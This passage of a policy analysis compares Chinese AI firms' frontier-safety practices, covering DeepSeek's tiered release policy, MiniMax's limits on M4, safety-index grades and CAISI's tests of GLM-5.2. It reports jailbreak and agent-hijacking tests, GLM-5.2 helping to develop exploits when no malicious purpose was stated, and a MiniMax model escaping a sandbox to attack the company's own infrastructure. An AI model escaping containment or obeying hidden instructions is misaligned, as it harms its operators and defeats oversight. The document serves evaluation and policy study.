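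*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release. It must complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. It also needs explicit approval from its new AI ethics committee.

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Yicai Global reported that they come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release weights at L2 or L3. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. That separation is useful, but the people who make the final decision still work for a company that benefits from releasing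 its models.

For each danger, DeepSeek will record how severe and how likely it is, and how uncertain the estimate is and why. It will also record how much danger the model adds to what already exists (the marginal contribution) and how much it adds to a danger that builds up over many releases (the cumulative contribution). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

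DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. The card will confirm that the company completed its risk assessment, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and explain the decision to release the model. Outsiders will be able to check at the next release whether DeepSeek has kept this promise, which is stronger than anything in the Chinese commitments it signed in 2024.

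Other safeguards are weaker. 程 reported that DeepSeek will forbid harmful uses in its licences and terms of use, follow public reports of problems after a release and accept complaints, but a criminal can ignore a licence. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has released most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use the software. To forbid harmful uses, the company would have to add terms or change the licence.

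METR's analysis of the twelve earlier frameworks makes a useful comparison. It counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of twelve | DeepSeek's policy as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Tiers relative to other models, plus red lines |
| Protection of weights against theft | 11 | General promise |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | Yes |
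| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None reported |
| Testing for a model's full abilities | 7 | Partial: tests without filters |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Before release |
| Accountability | 12 | Ethics committee and model cards |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Meant to evolve; no schedule reported |

DeepSeek's policy would fit on METR's list. Its main gap is that the reported conditions for halting apply only to release, whereas the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. This matters because a developer that trains such a model but does not release it still has to protect it from thieves and from its own employees.

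The count does not measure how strict each element is. ChinaTechNews pointed out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the safety margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that the company found a margin but not how large it was. 刘 doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

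DeepSeek had allowed some outside scrutiny a week before it published the policy. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), agreed the fee in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI also helped to write the Shanghai framework, so it both influenced the categories in DeepSeek's policy and assessed DeepSeek's model.

### An invented model in DeepSeek's tiers

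Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 on how much it could contribute to each kind of harm. The numbers are invented. DeepSeek's experts would weigh several tests rather than rely on a single score.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Most advanced model | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 84 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 58 | L2 |
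| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 49 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |

DeepSeek first considers the online service. Its filters block most requests for help with attacks, and the company can close the accounts of people who keep trying. The testers find the remaining risk acceptable, so DeepSeek puts Heron on its website.

Releasing the weights requires a separate decision, for which DeepSeek tests Heron again without the filters. In manipulation and loss of control, Heron ranks below the strongest open-weight model and passes the ordinary assessment. In chemistry and biology it is at L2, so the company carries out a red-line analysis, removes some dangerous material from the training data, retrains the model and asks the committee for approval.

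The risk of cyberattacks is the obstacle to releasing Heron's weights. Suppose DeepSeek's red line is a model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without expert help. If Heron fails at this in every test and fails at several of the necessary steps, the committee might find a safety margin, record it and approve the release. If Heron succeeds even occasionally, there is no margin, and DeepSeek could either keep the weights private and continue to offer the filtered service, or try to remove the hacking ability and test the new version.

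### Thresholds that move with competitors

Now suppose that DeepSeek withholds Heron's weights, and three months later a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 86 on cyberattacks. Heron still scores 84, which is now below the strongest open-weight model, so it falls from L3 to L1 in that area even though it is no safer than before.

DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis or a documented safety margin for cyberattacks. It could still refuse to release Heron, because the rule against unacceptable remaining risk applies at every tier. But the company would have dropped its most demanding check just when the danger from open-weight models had grown.

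There is a reasonable argument for such a rule. If criminals can already download a more dangerous model, withholding Heron protects few people and denies its benefits to honest users. An L1 release also cannot raise the maximum danger by itself, because it is by definition weaker than a model already available. Only an L2 or L3 release, or one by a company without such rules, can do that.

The argument is weaker when the second model is easier to misuse than the first. Heron might be cheaper to run, better in certain languages or easier to retrain, so it could reach people who would never have used the rival's model. Several similar releases may also create a large danger together, even if each adds only a little. DeepSeek seems to have recognised this problem, since it records a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. But a cumulative estimate will not help much if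 the company examines a model less closely because it is in a low tier.

Under such a rule, a single reckless release by any developer would lower the requirements for every company that uses tiers like DeepSeek's. The upper boundary also moves when American companies release stronger closed models. A Chinese model that would have been at L3 can then fall to L2, where DeepSeek no longer has to find a documented margin.

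Some of the frameworks that METR examined avoid this by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a baseline without generative AI. A rival's new release changes neither baseline. Meta's thresholds are closer to DeepSeek's because they depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which it no longer does once another model can enable the same scenario.

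DeepSeek's red lines could set a fixed limit if the company defined them by the harm a model can do and applied them at every tier. The tiers would then determine how much extra work a release needs, and a competitor's release could never make an intolerable model acceptable.

### MiniMax's limits on M4

In early December 2026, MiniMax restricted M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, apparently without having published a risk framework. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company examined. Few people could run a model that large at home, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough computers.

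MiniMax disclosed test results for M4. Ma reported that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. Ma also reported that it had found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and had combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its internal defences.

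MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of M4 and delayed the release of the weights. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), relying on the South China Morning Post, reports that the company's head of AI safety said an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. Submitted algorithms are not necessarily standards in use, so these results do not show that bank data or private messages are at risk.

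Accounts differ on which model broke the ciphers. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) credited an internal model called MIM and described the public M4 as a version with weaker attack skills. Ma credited M4. Both could be right if MIM is an unrestricted version of M4.

The difference matters for a later release of the weights. If MiniMax only trained M4 not to use its attack skills, users might recover those skills with further training. They would have much less to recover if the public model never had the strongest skills.

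MiniMax came close to doing what the Seoul commitments require. It tested for a severe risk, found one, limited access and told the public. But it does not seem to have stated a threshold in advance or explained what would have to change before it released the weights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it would treat its next model the same way. MiniMax also had a commercial reason to publish the results, because they advertised M4's abilities.

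Zhipu appears to have disclosed less about severe risks than MiniMax and DeepSeek, neither of which is known to be on the Entity List. CAISI found no results from Zhipu on hacking ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. The comparison is not quite fair, since M4 came almost six months later and its test results were harder to ignore. The gap is only weak support for the hypothesis that the sanction reduced participation, because it did not appear until late 2026, nearly two years after the listing.

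Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot do not appear to have published policies with risk thresholds. Ma wrote that the three companies had "reportedly" announced new restrictions to curb misuse of their models, but named no document and gave no details. The restrictions could be as modest as a new filter on an online service.

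## How outside bodies score and test the firms' safety work

Outside evaluators rate Zhipu's safety work as weak, but generally no weaker than that of Chinese competitors not on the Entity List. Zhipu also answered a detailed safety survey from an American non-profit in 2025 and 2026, which is the most direct evidence that it was still willing to deal with a US safety body after the listing.

### The AI Safety Index

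Zhipu cited an American ranking of AI companies as a credential in its prospectus. The fourth edition of that ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their own fields, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

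The institute converted the letter grades into numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table gives the 2026 grades of the three Chinese companies and of the highest- and lowest-scoring American companies.

| Domain | Main evidence | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI |
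|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | F | F | F | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules for severe risks | D- | D- | F | B- | D |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | D- | F | B | F |
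| Information sharing | Technical disclosure, pledges, policy positions | D | D | D- | B+ | D |
| Overall | | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |

Zhipu came fifth with 0.88 points. Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alibaba scored 0.87, which is not a meaningful difference from Zhipu. DeepSeek scored 0.47, and the French developer Mistral came last with 0.33. The experts considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparation for incidents. But they wrote that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and said the same of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

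Zhipu's best grade was a C- in current harms, where the evidence is mostly about how models behave and what has gone wrong in practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored one step higher. In risk assessment, where a company has to show its own tests, Zhipu got an F and the other two got a C+. The gap between Zhipu and the American companies is therefore wider in what they document than in how their models score on benchmarks.

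Four companies, including all three Chinese ones, had no risk framework. Publishing one would have helped Zhipu's overall grade only a little. If Zhipu had matched Meta's C- for frameworks, its total would have risen by about a sixth of a point, to roughly 1.05, a D. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' frameworks, gave the institute the indicators for this domain and the underlying evidence. The institute's experts set the grades, but SaferAI's own ratings are still not an independent check on this part of the index.

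The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June. DeepSeek's F for frameworks is out of date because the company published its policy on severe risks on 3 December. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 two weeks after the cutoff.

### Grades before and after the listing

The institute published the index's first edition in December 2024, a month before BIS listed Zhipu, so the index is one of the few outside measures with data from before the listing.

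| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

Zhipu's grade fell from a D to an F in the first edition after the listing, then returned to a D by winter while the company was still on the list. The fall is consistent with the sanction having reduced Zhipu's participation, though the recovery weakens that explanation. The index, then only in its second edition, also changed when Zhipu's grade fell, and the American companies all rose in the same edition. If American developers were improving while Zhipu stood still, stricter expectations could have lowered its grade without any change in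 its conduct.

Zhipu's grade fell again in 2026, as did those of DeepSeek, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List, fell further than Zhipu. In the two editions that graded all three Chinese companies, Zhipu's grades were at least as high as the other two companies' grades. The grades are therefore little evidence that the listing made Zhipu less careful than its competitors, though two to four grades for each Chinese company are too few to rule out a small effect.

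The listing could have directly affected one indicator in the 2026 edition, military use of AI, which the institute added to the current harms domain. Its experts read that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek faced US allegations of supporting China's army, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny. An expert who believed the allegation could have marked Zhipu down for what BIS had accused it of. Any distortion was probably small, because the experts explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case and Zhipu scored best on current harms of all its domains.

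### Zhipu's answers to the survey

In July 2025, six months after Zhipu was added to the Entity List, the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from only three companies: Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI. It published none from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The institute sent out a new survey of 35 questions in April 2026, and five of the nine companies replied. Zhipu was again the only Chinese company to reply, although Alibaba and DeepSeek had not been sanctioned.

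The questions let a reader compare what Zhipu said about itself in the two years.

| Subject | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Published, with implementation in progress | None published |
| Plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control | Internal only, because its models had not reached that level | Internal only, because solutions were still uncertain |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
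| Emergency measures | Four of the five listed | All five, now including a live drill |
| Model whose risk is unacceptable | Written policy of notifying a regulator | The same |
| Training a model to excel at dangerous tasks, as a test before release | Five areas | One area |

Zhipu's answers about its risk framework contradict each other. METR found no Zhipu framework in its reviews in early 2025 and that December, which makes it less likely that Zhipu withdrew one between the two surveys. Whoever filled in the first survey more likely had internal rules or a general pledge in mind, or chose the wrong option. In 2026 Zhipu selected "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that option, so the "yet" is not a promise by Zhipu to publish one.

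The institute could not verify most of the other answers. For example, Zhipu has a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, but it has not publicly disclosed such a limit, if it has one.

The last row of the table covers the kind of test that open-weight developers most need, in which a developer deliberately trains a copy of its model to be good at something dangerous and measures how capable it becomes. A criminal who downloads the weights could do the same, so this test estimates the danger better than testing a version trained to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 Zhipu said it had done this for biology, chemistry, persuasion, cyberattacks and politics, while OpenAI and xAI said they had not done it. In 2026 Zhipu reported only tests for deceptive or autonomous behaviour.

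The change looks like a large retreat, but Zhipu gave both answers after the listing, and it gave the first on the same form in which it wrongly said it had published a framework. The company may also have overstated routine tests in 2025 and corrected itself a year later. If it did run tests in five areas, the more important failing is that it did not publish the results.

Zhipu also said in 2026 that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had also worked with CAISI. Zhipu's answer covered evaluators from any country, and the firm did not say that any had refused. An American evaluator might well turn down a firm on the Entity List, but the US sanction would hardly have deterred evaluators in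 China.

Answering a survey takes a few hours of staff time and does not commit a company to anything. Zhipu could also hope for a better grade to show investors, because the Future of Life Institute counts participation in the survey as one of its indicators. This fits the hypothesis that the sanction gave Zhipu a reason to display its safety work, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had the same incentive to improve their grades and did not answer. Zhipu's replies, including an unflattering one about its framework, are good evidence that the listing did not end its contact with American safety organisations. They don't show whether it would agree to a more demanding request from an American body, such as access to a model before release.

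### Results published at release

SemiAnalysis checked whether and when developers had published a safety result for each model, which is narrower than what the institute's experts graded. Only nine of the 857 Chinese models it reviewed had a published result by the day of release.

SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the count, lists the companies as ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to the report, SemiAnalysis counted only specific results that a developer had tied to a specific version of a model, not general statements about safety. The results could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities.

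For another 16 models, the developer published results only after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. With a typical delay, anyone could download an open-weight model for six weeks before its results were published.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were improving fastest, and 93% of them had no published result. The nine results that appeared on time were often thin. Four described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered its abilities in cyberattacks or biology. SemiAnalysis counted a single score the same as a long report, so the figure of 1% of models with results at release, if anything, overstates serious disclosure.

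The count shows that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. It has no American comparison group, so it does not show how much less often they publish them than American developers would under the same definition. The sanction on Zhipu cannot explain the low total, because eight of the nine companies are Zhipu's competitors.

According to SecurityLab, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest of all the models to having an assessment of dangerous abilities at release. Zhipu released it by mid-September 2026, about three months after its predecessor, GLM-5.2, for which the firm had reported no safety results. By this account, Zhipu had begun to disclose something about severe risks before MiniMax announced its limits on M4 and before DeepSeek published its policy.

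"Closest" may not mean very close in such a poor field. Still, Zhipu was ahead of most of its unlisted rivals 20 months after the sanction, which counts somewhat against the idea that the listing made it more secretive. The change also came quickly, between two versions of the same model family, which suggests a recent decision or new pressure in the summer of 2026 more than a slow reaction to the January 2025 listing.

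### How GLM-5.2 behaved in tests

A company can publish little and still train its models carefully, so it helps to look at the models themselves. The most detailed outside test of a Zhipu model is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The agency examined how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals), and resists hijacking when used as an agent.

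The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one. The model still refused most requests with that jailbreak, which also tended to make its answers less detailed.

When the testers did not state a malicious purpose, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. They gave it ten tasks in which an agent had to develop a working attack on a known software flaw, with up to 300 turns for each. Its safeguards therefore seem to react mainly to how a request sounds. That is a serious gap, because a competent attacker has no reason to reveal a malicious purpose. But security researchers do the same kind of work to find and repair flaws, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. Hugging Face's staff chose GLM-5.2 for this reason after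 closed models had refused their requests.

The gap's importance also depends on the model's skill. On the full set of 41 such flaws, GLM-5.2 achieved about 21% of the goals, compared with about 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 285 hacking puzzles, it solved about 39%, ahead of an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, though well behind the best closed American models.

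GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. The graders checked whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count against a model even though it would be of little help.

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or calendar entry, so that the agent works for the attacker. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks in a simulated office, with four malicious goals, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to search for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

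These results are better than Zhipu's silence about safeguards and hijacking would suggest, and Zhipu could have advertised some of them. GLM-5.2 did better on biology and hijacking than other Chinese models, including at least one from a developer that is not on the Entity List. The listing had evidently not led Zhipu to neglect safeguards more than its rivals did. No comparable test exists of a GLM model from before 2025, so nobody can say whether Zhipu would have done even better without the listing.

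All the refusal results are minimum estimates of the danger, because CAISI used only prompts and did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

### Differences among Chinese models

Results for other Chinese models vary so much that a modest effect of the listing would be hard to see. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports jailbreak tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risks. Among the Chinese models, MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak, DeepSeek's V3.2 resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42%, and two Alibaba models 84% and 32%. Of the US models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 resisted every jailbreak and GPT-4.5 resisted 97%.

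Holistic AI did not include a Zhipu model in these results, but they show why a single result for one GLM model deserves caution. The two Alibaba models scored 52 points apart, so an evaluator who tested only the weaker one would get a very different impression of Alibaba's commitment to safety than one who tested only the stronger.

CAICT, which runs the Chinese industry commitments, has tested Zhipu's models too. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to the ChinAI newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which includes a translation of a CAICT report, one model received the best rating, "controllable risk". Three were rated low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two with some other rating. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers cannot tell from them how Zhipu compares with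 the other two companies. CAICT has since announced a new round of tests for 2026.

CAICT's tests show that an evaluator close to the Chinese government also finds many problems with Chinese models. They also show that at least some Chinese models have undergone safety testing that the low disclosure figures leave out, because SemiAnalysis's method would miss tests whose results the public cannot match to a model.

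### Whether the measures are fair to Chinese companies

Most of these measures reward a company for publishing the kinds of documents that are normal in the United States. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objected to the idea that China still has to be brought into AI governance. China already has an extensive system of rules, assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. A Chinese developer that reports to its regulator may see little point in also writing a voluntary policy for foreign readers. On this view, a low score can reflect a different system rather than carelessness.

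The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. It explained that national rules can require safety assessments before release and that companies face fines, suspension or the loss of a licence. Even draft standards influence what companies do. The experts' comment about Zhipu's rating implies that they gave credit for this regulation, so it probably raised the Chinese companies' grades.

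Regulation is a weaker excuse for saying nothing about severe risks, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covered those risks when the experts graded the companies. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 issued a safety framework that mentions models improving themselves, deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated environments, but SecurityLab noted that it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. Chinese regulators may hold unpublished files on illegal content and data protection, but the law did not require Zhipu to show them whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

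Some indicators in the index also poorly suit any Chinese company. The institute checks whether companies report to the G7 on their AI practices and whether they have signed the European Union's code of practice. It also checks whether they prevent users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. An evaluator who reads mainly English may overlook documents in Chinese.

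Most of these biases apply to Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba alike. They make it risky to compare Zhipu with Anthropic, but they have much less effect on the comparison relevant to the Entity List, which is between Zhipu, which is on the list, and its Chinese competitors that are not. They may favour Zhipu slightly, because it wants foreign customers and so has a reason to explain itself in English.

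It is also debatable whether a lower score for open weights is a bias, since a test would be misleading if it ignored that a safeguard disappears once users control the model. The comparison with American models is easier to criticize. CAISI tested those models' safeguards with the developers' additional filters switched on, as ordinary customers would encounter them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its website or paid service. This is a fair test of what someone can download, but Zhipu's own service might refuse more requests, and CAISI acknowledged that its results could differ from the service's.

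CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so its staff might be inclined to present a sanctioned Chinese company as dangerous, or as less advanced than it claims. They did dispute Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In their own test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI has not made that test public, which keeps models from being trained on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

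The rest of the assessment does not look like an attempt to discredit Zhipu. The agency said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, reported that it resisted hijacking better than its open rivals, and reproduced two of Zhipu's own benchmark results to check that it was running the model correctly. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, including the one in which the model never refused to develop an attack. The questions about biology and malicious cyber requests are private, so readers have to trust the agency on those results.

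## Other explanations for what the firms did

Zhipu and its competitors faced four other pressures in the two years after the listing: Chinese regulation, dependence on open-weight releases, models that were becoming dangerous in new ways, and the wishes of investors and foreign customers. Each of these could have led the firms to do much of what they did even if BIS had never listed Zhipu.

### Chinese regulation and official pressure

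A Chinese AI company has more to gain and lose from its own government than from a US list. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, pointed out that the Entity List only restricts what Chinese companies can obtain. Chinese subsidies and rules on market access do more to shape what they produce. In 2026, for example, Beijing was enrolling AI developers in a scheme that gave them vouchers for computing power. Companies will write safety documents if officials want them, but the public may never see any if officials prefer private reports.

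The fullest official account of severe risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The standards committee drew it up with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of China's main internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, and it calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. Its section on supply chains counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips, software and tools. Chinese officials can therefore use the same document to object to measures like the Entity List and to ask for more safety work.

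The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. TC260 has also moved quickly from earlier versions to technical standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 drafted a plan of standards four months after the first version. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for six years. DeepSeek's policy appeared eleven weeks after version 3.0, so the company may have been preparing for rules it expected to become compulsory.

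In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce also led meetings with Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, the limits could cover open as well as closed models. One of them said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Officials had not decided anything, and any limits might apply only to future models. Because such limits threatened its open releases, Zhipu had a reason to show Chinese officials that it could release models responsibly, regardless of what BIS thought.

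On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports and asked for comments, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) explains. The ministries exempted technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, which leaves some doubt about whether publishing new weights for the first time would count as an export. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

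The draft could still affect cooperation on safety. Using a model through a website or paid service would not count as an export, but sending restricted technology abroad for someone to run locally would. If Zhipu wanted an American institute to test the hacking ability of an unreleased model, it could more easily give the institute remote access than send it the weights. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), Chinese authorities have also been able, since 15 September 2026, to impose exit bans on citizens whose breaches of technology export rules may endanger national industrial or technological security. A Zhipu engineer might therefore decline an invitation to a closed technical workshop abroad because of Chinese law rather than the Entity List.

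Most of these measures came too late to explain Zhipu's early conduct. The company missed the Seoul deadline in February 2025, more than a year before the ministry's talks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that revisions to China's Cybersecurity Law added an article promising better monitoring of AI risks, but these also came after the deadline, in October 2025.

Regulation also does a poor job of explaining the differences among companies, since the same rules apply to all of them. Alibaba attended the July talks and helped with TC260's second framework, but it does not appear to have published a risk framework of its own. Official pressure to publish one may also have been weak. TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and Sheehan and Singer found that controlling political content was the main motive for China's binding AI rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety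 in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### Dependence on open-weight releases

A developer whose business depends on publishing weights has a commercial reason not to promise that it will sometimes withhold them. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success in early 2025 how much attention an open release can bring when they are looking for investors and staff. The chip shortage gives them another reason to publish weights, because a start-up with few chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model, whereas people who download the weights supply their own computing power.

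Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that most American developers instead charge people to use their models, which helps to recover the cost of training. A closed developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can add a filter and keep selling access, but an open-weight developer may have to cancel the release that was meant to build its reputation.

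Some Chinese companies have not settled on a business model. Technicians at Moonshot told a contributor to The Strategist that their research team favoured open source, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models (*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*). Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) judged the long-term viability of Chinese open-weight strategies uncertain. Managers who don't know how they will release next year's model have little reason to publish rules about it now.

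Mistral, which is known for open-weight models, fits this explanation. By December 2025 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul either, although the United States had not sanctioned it. But Meta published a framework while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek has now published one while releasing the weights of its own models. A company that releases its weights can therefore still adopt a halting rule, although doing so is harder.

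This explanation is also hard to separate from US policy. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, described open weights as part of China's response to American bans on computing exports. If US restrictions made Chinese companies depend more on open releases, and that dependence discouraged frameworks, then the restrictions indirectly affected safety promises. Most of that effect would come from the chip limits rather than the Entity List, since Zhipu's open releases began long before its listing.

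### Models that became better at hacking

Rising capability best explains the timing of the companies' recent caution. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until two weeks later. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk. Zhipu said that the model's hacking ability had improved faster than expected during post-training, when a developer refines a model's skills and behaviour after initial training.

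Tests by Anthropic suggest that the concern was justified. The company compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack on a software flaw through to the end. EconoTimes reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Shen (2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected American organisations. CAISI's combined results put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, but ahead of the other open-weight models it evaluated.

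Two weeks is a short delay for such a model, and Zhipu does not seem to have said what result would have made it withhold the weights permanently. Still, it held them back because of a severe risk, 19 months after the US added it to the Entity List. Zhipu may also have made the model more likely to refuse requests. A Hugging Face user complained in *More refusals than 5.2* that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than its predecessor, though one user's experience is weak evidence.

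Unlisted companies became more careful in the same few months. In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber abilities in its Kimi models. MiniMax's limits on M4 and DeepSeek's policy followed in December. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) had reported a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that defenders had only a short window before dangerous cyber abilities might become available without the safeguards of closed models. Unlike the Entity List, a danger common to all the leading developers explains why listed and unlisted firms changed together.

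However, dangerous ability does not explain which company wrote a framework. CAISI had already rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 above DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking, and GLM-5.3 was even stronger. If dangerous ability were enough to make a company publish thresholds, Zhipu should have done so before DeepSeek. Something else held Zhipu back or prompted DeepSeek to act, and Zhipu's Entity List listing is still one possible explanation.

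Marketing is another possible explanation. On the day it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu opened a website that said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented the model as a help to defenders. A developer that markets hacking ability as a benefit has a reason not to set a threshold above which that ability is intolerable.

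### Investors and foreign customers

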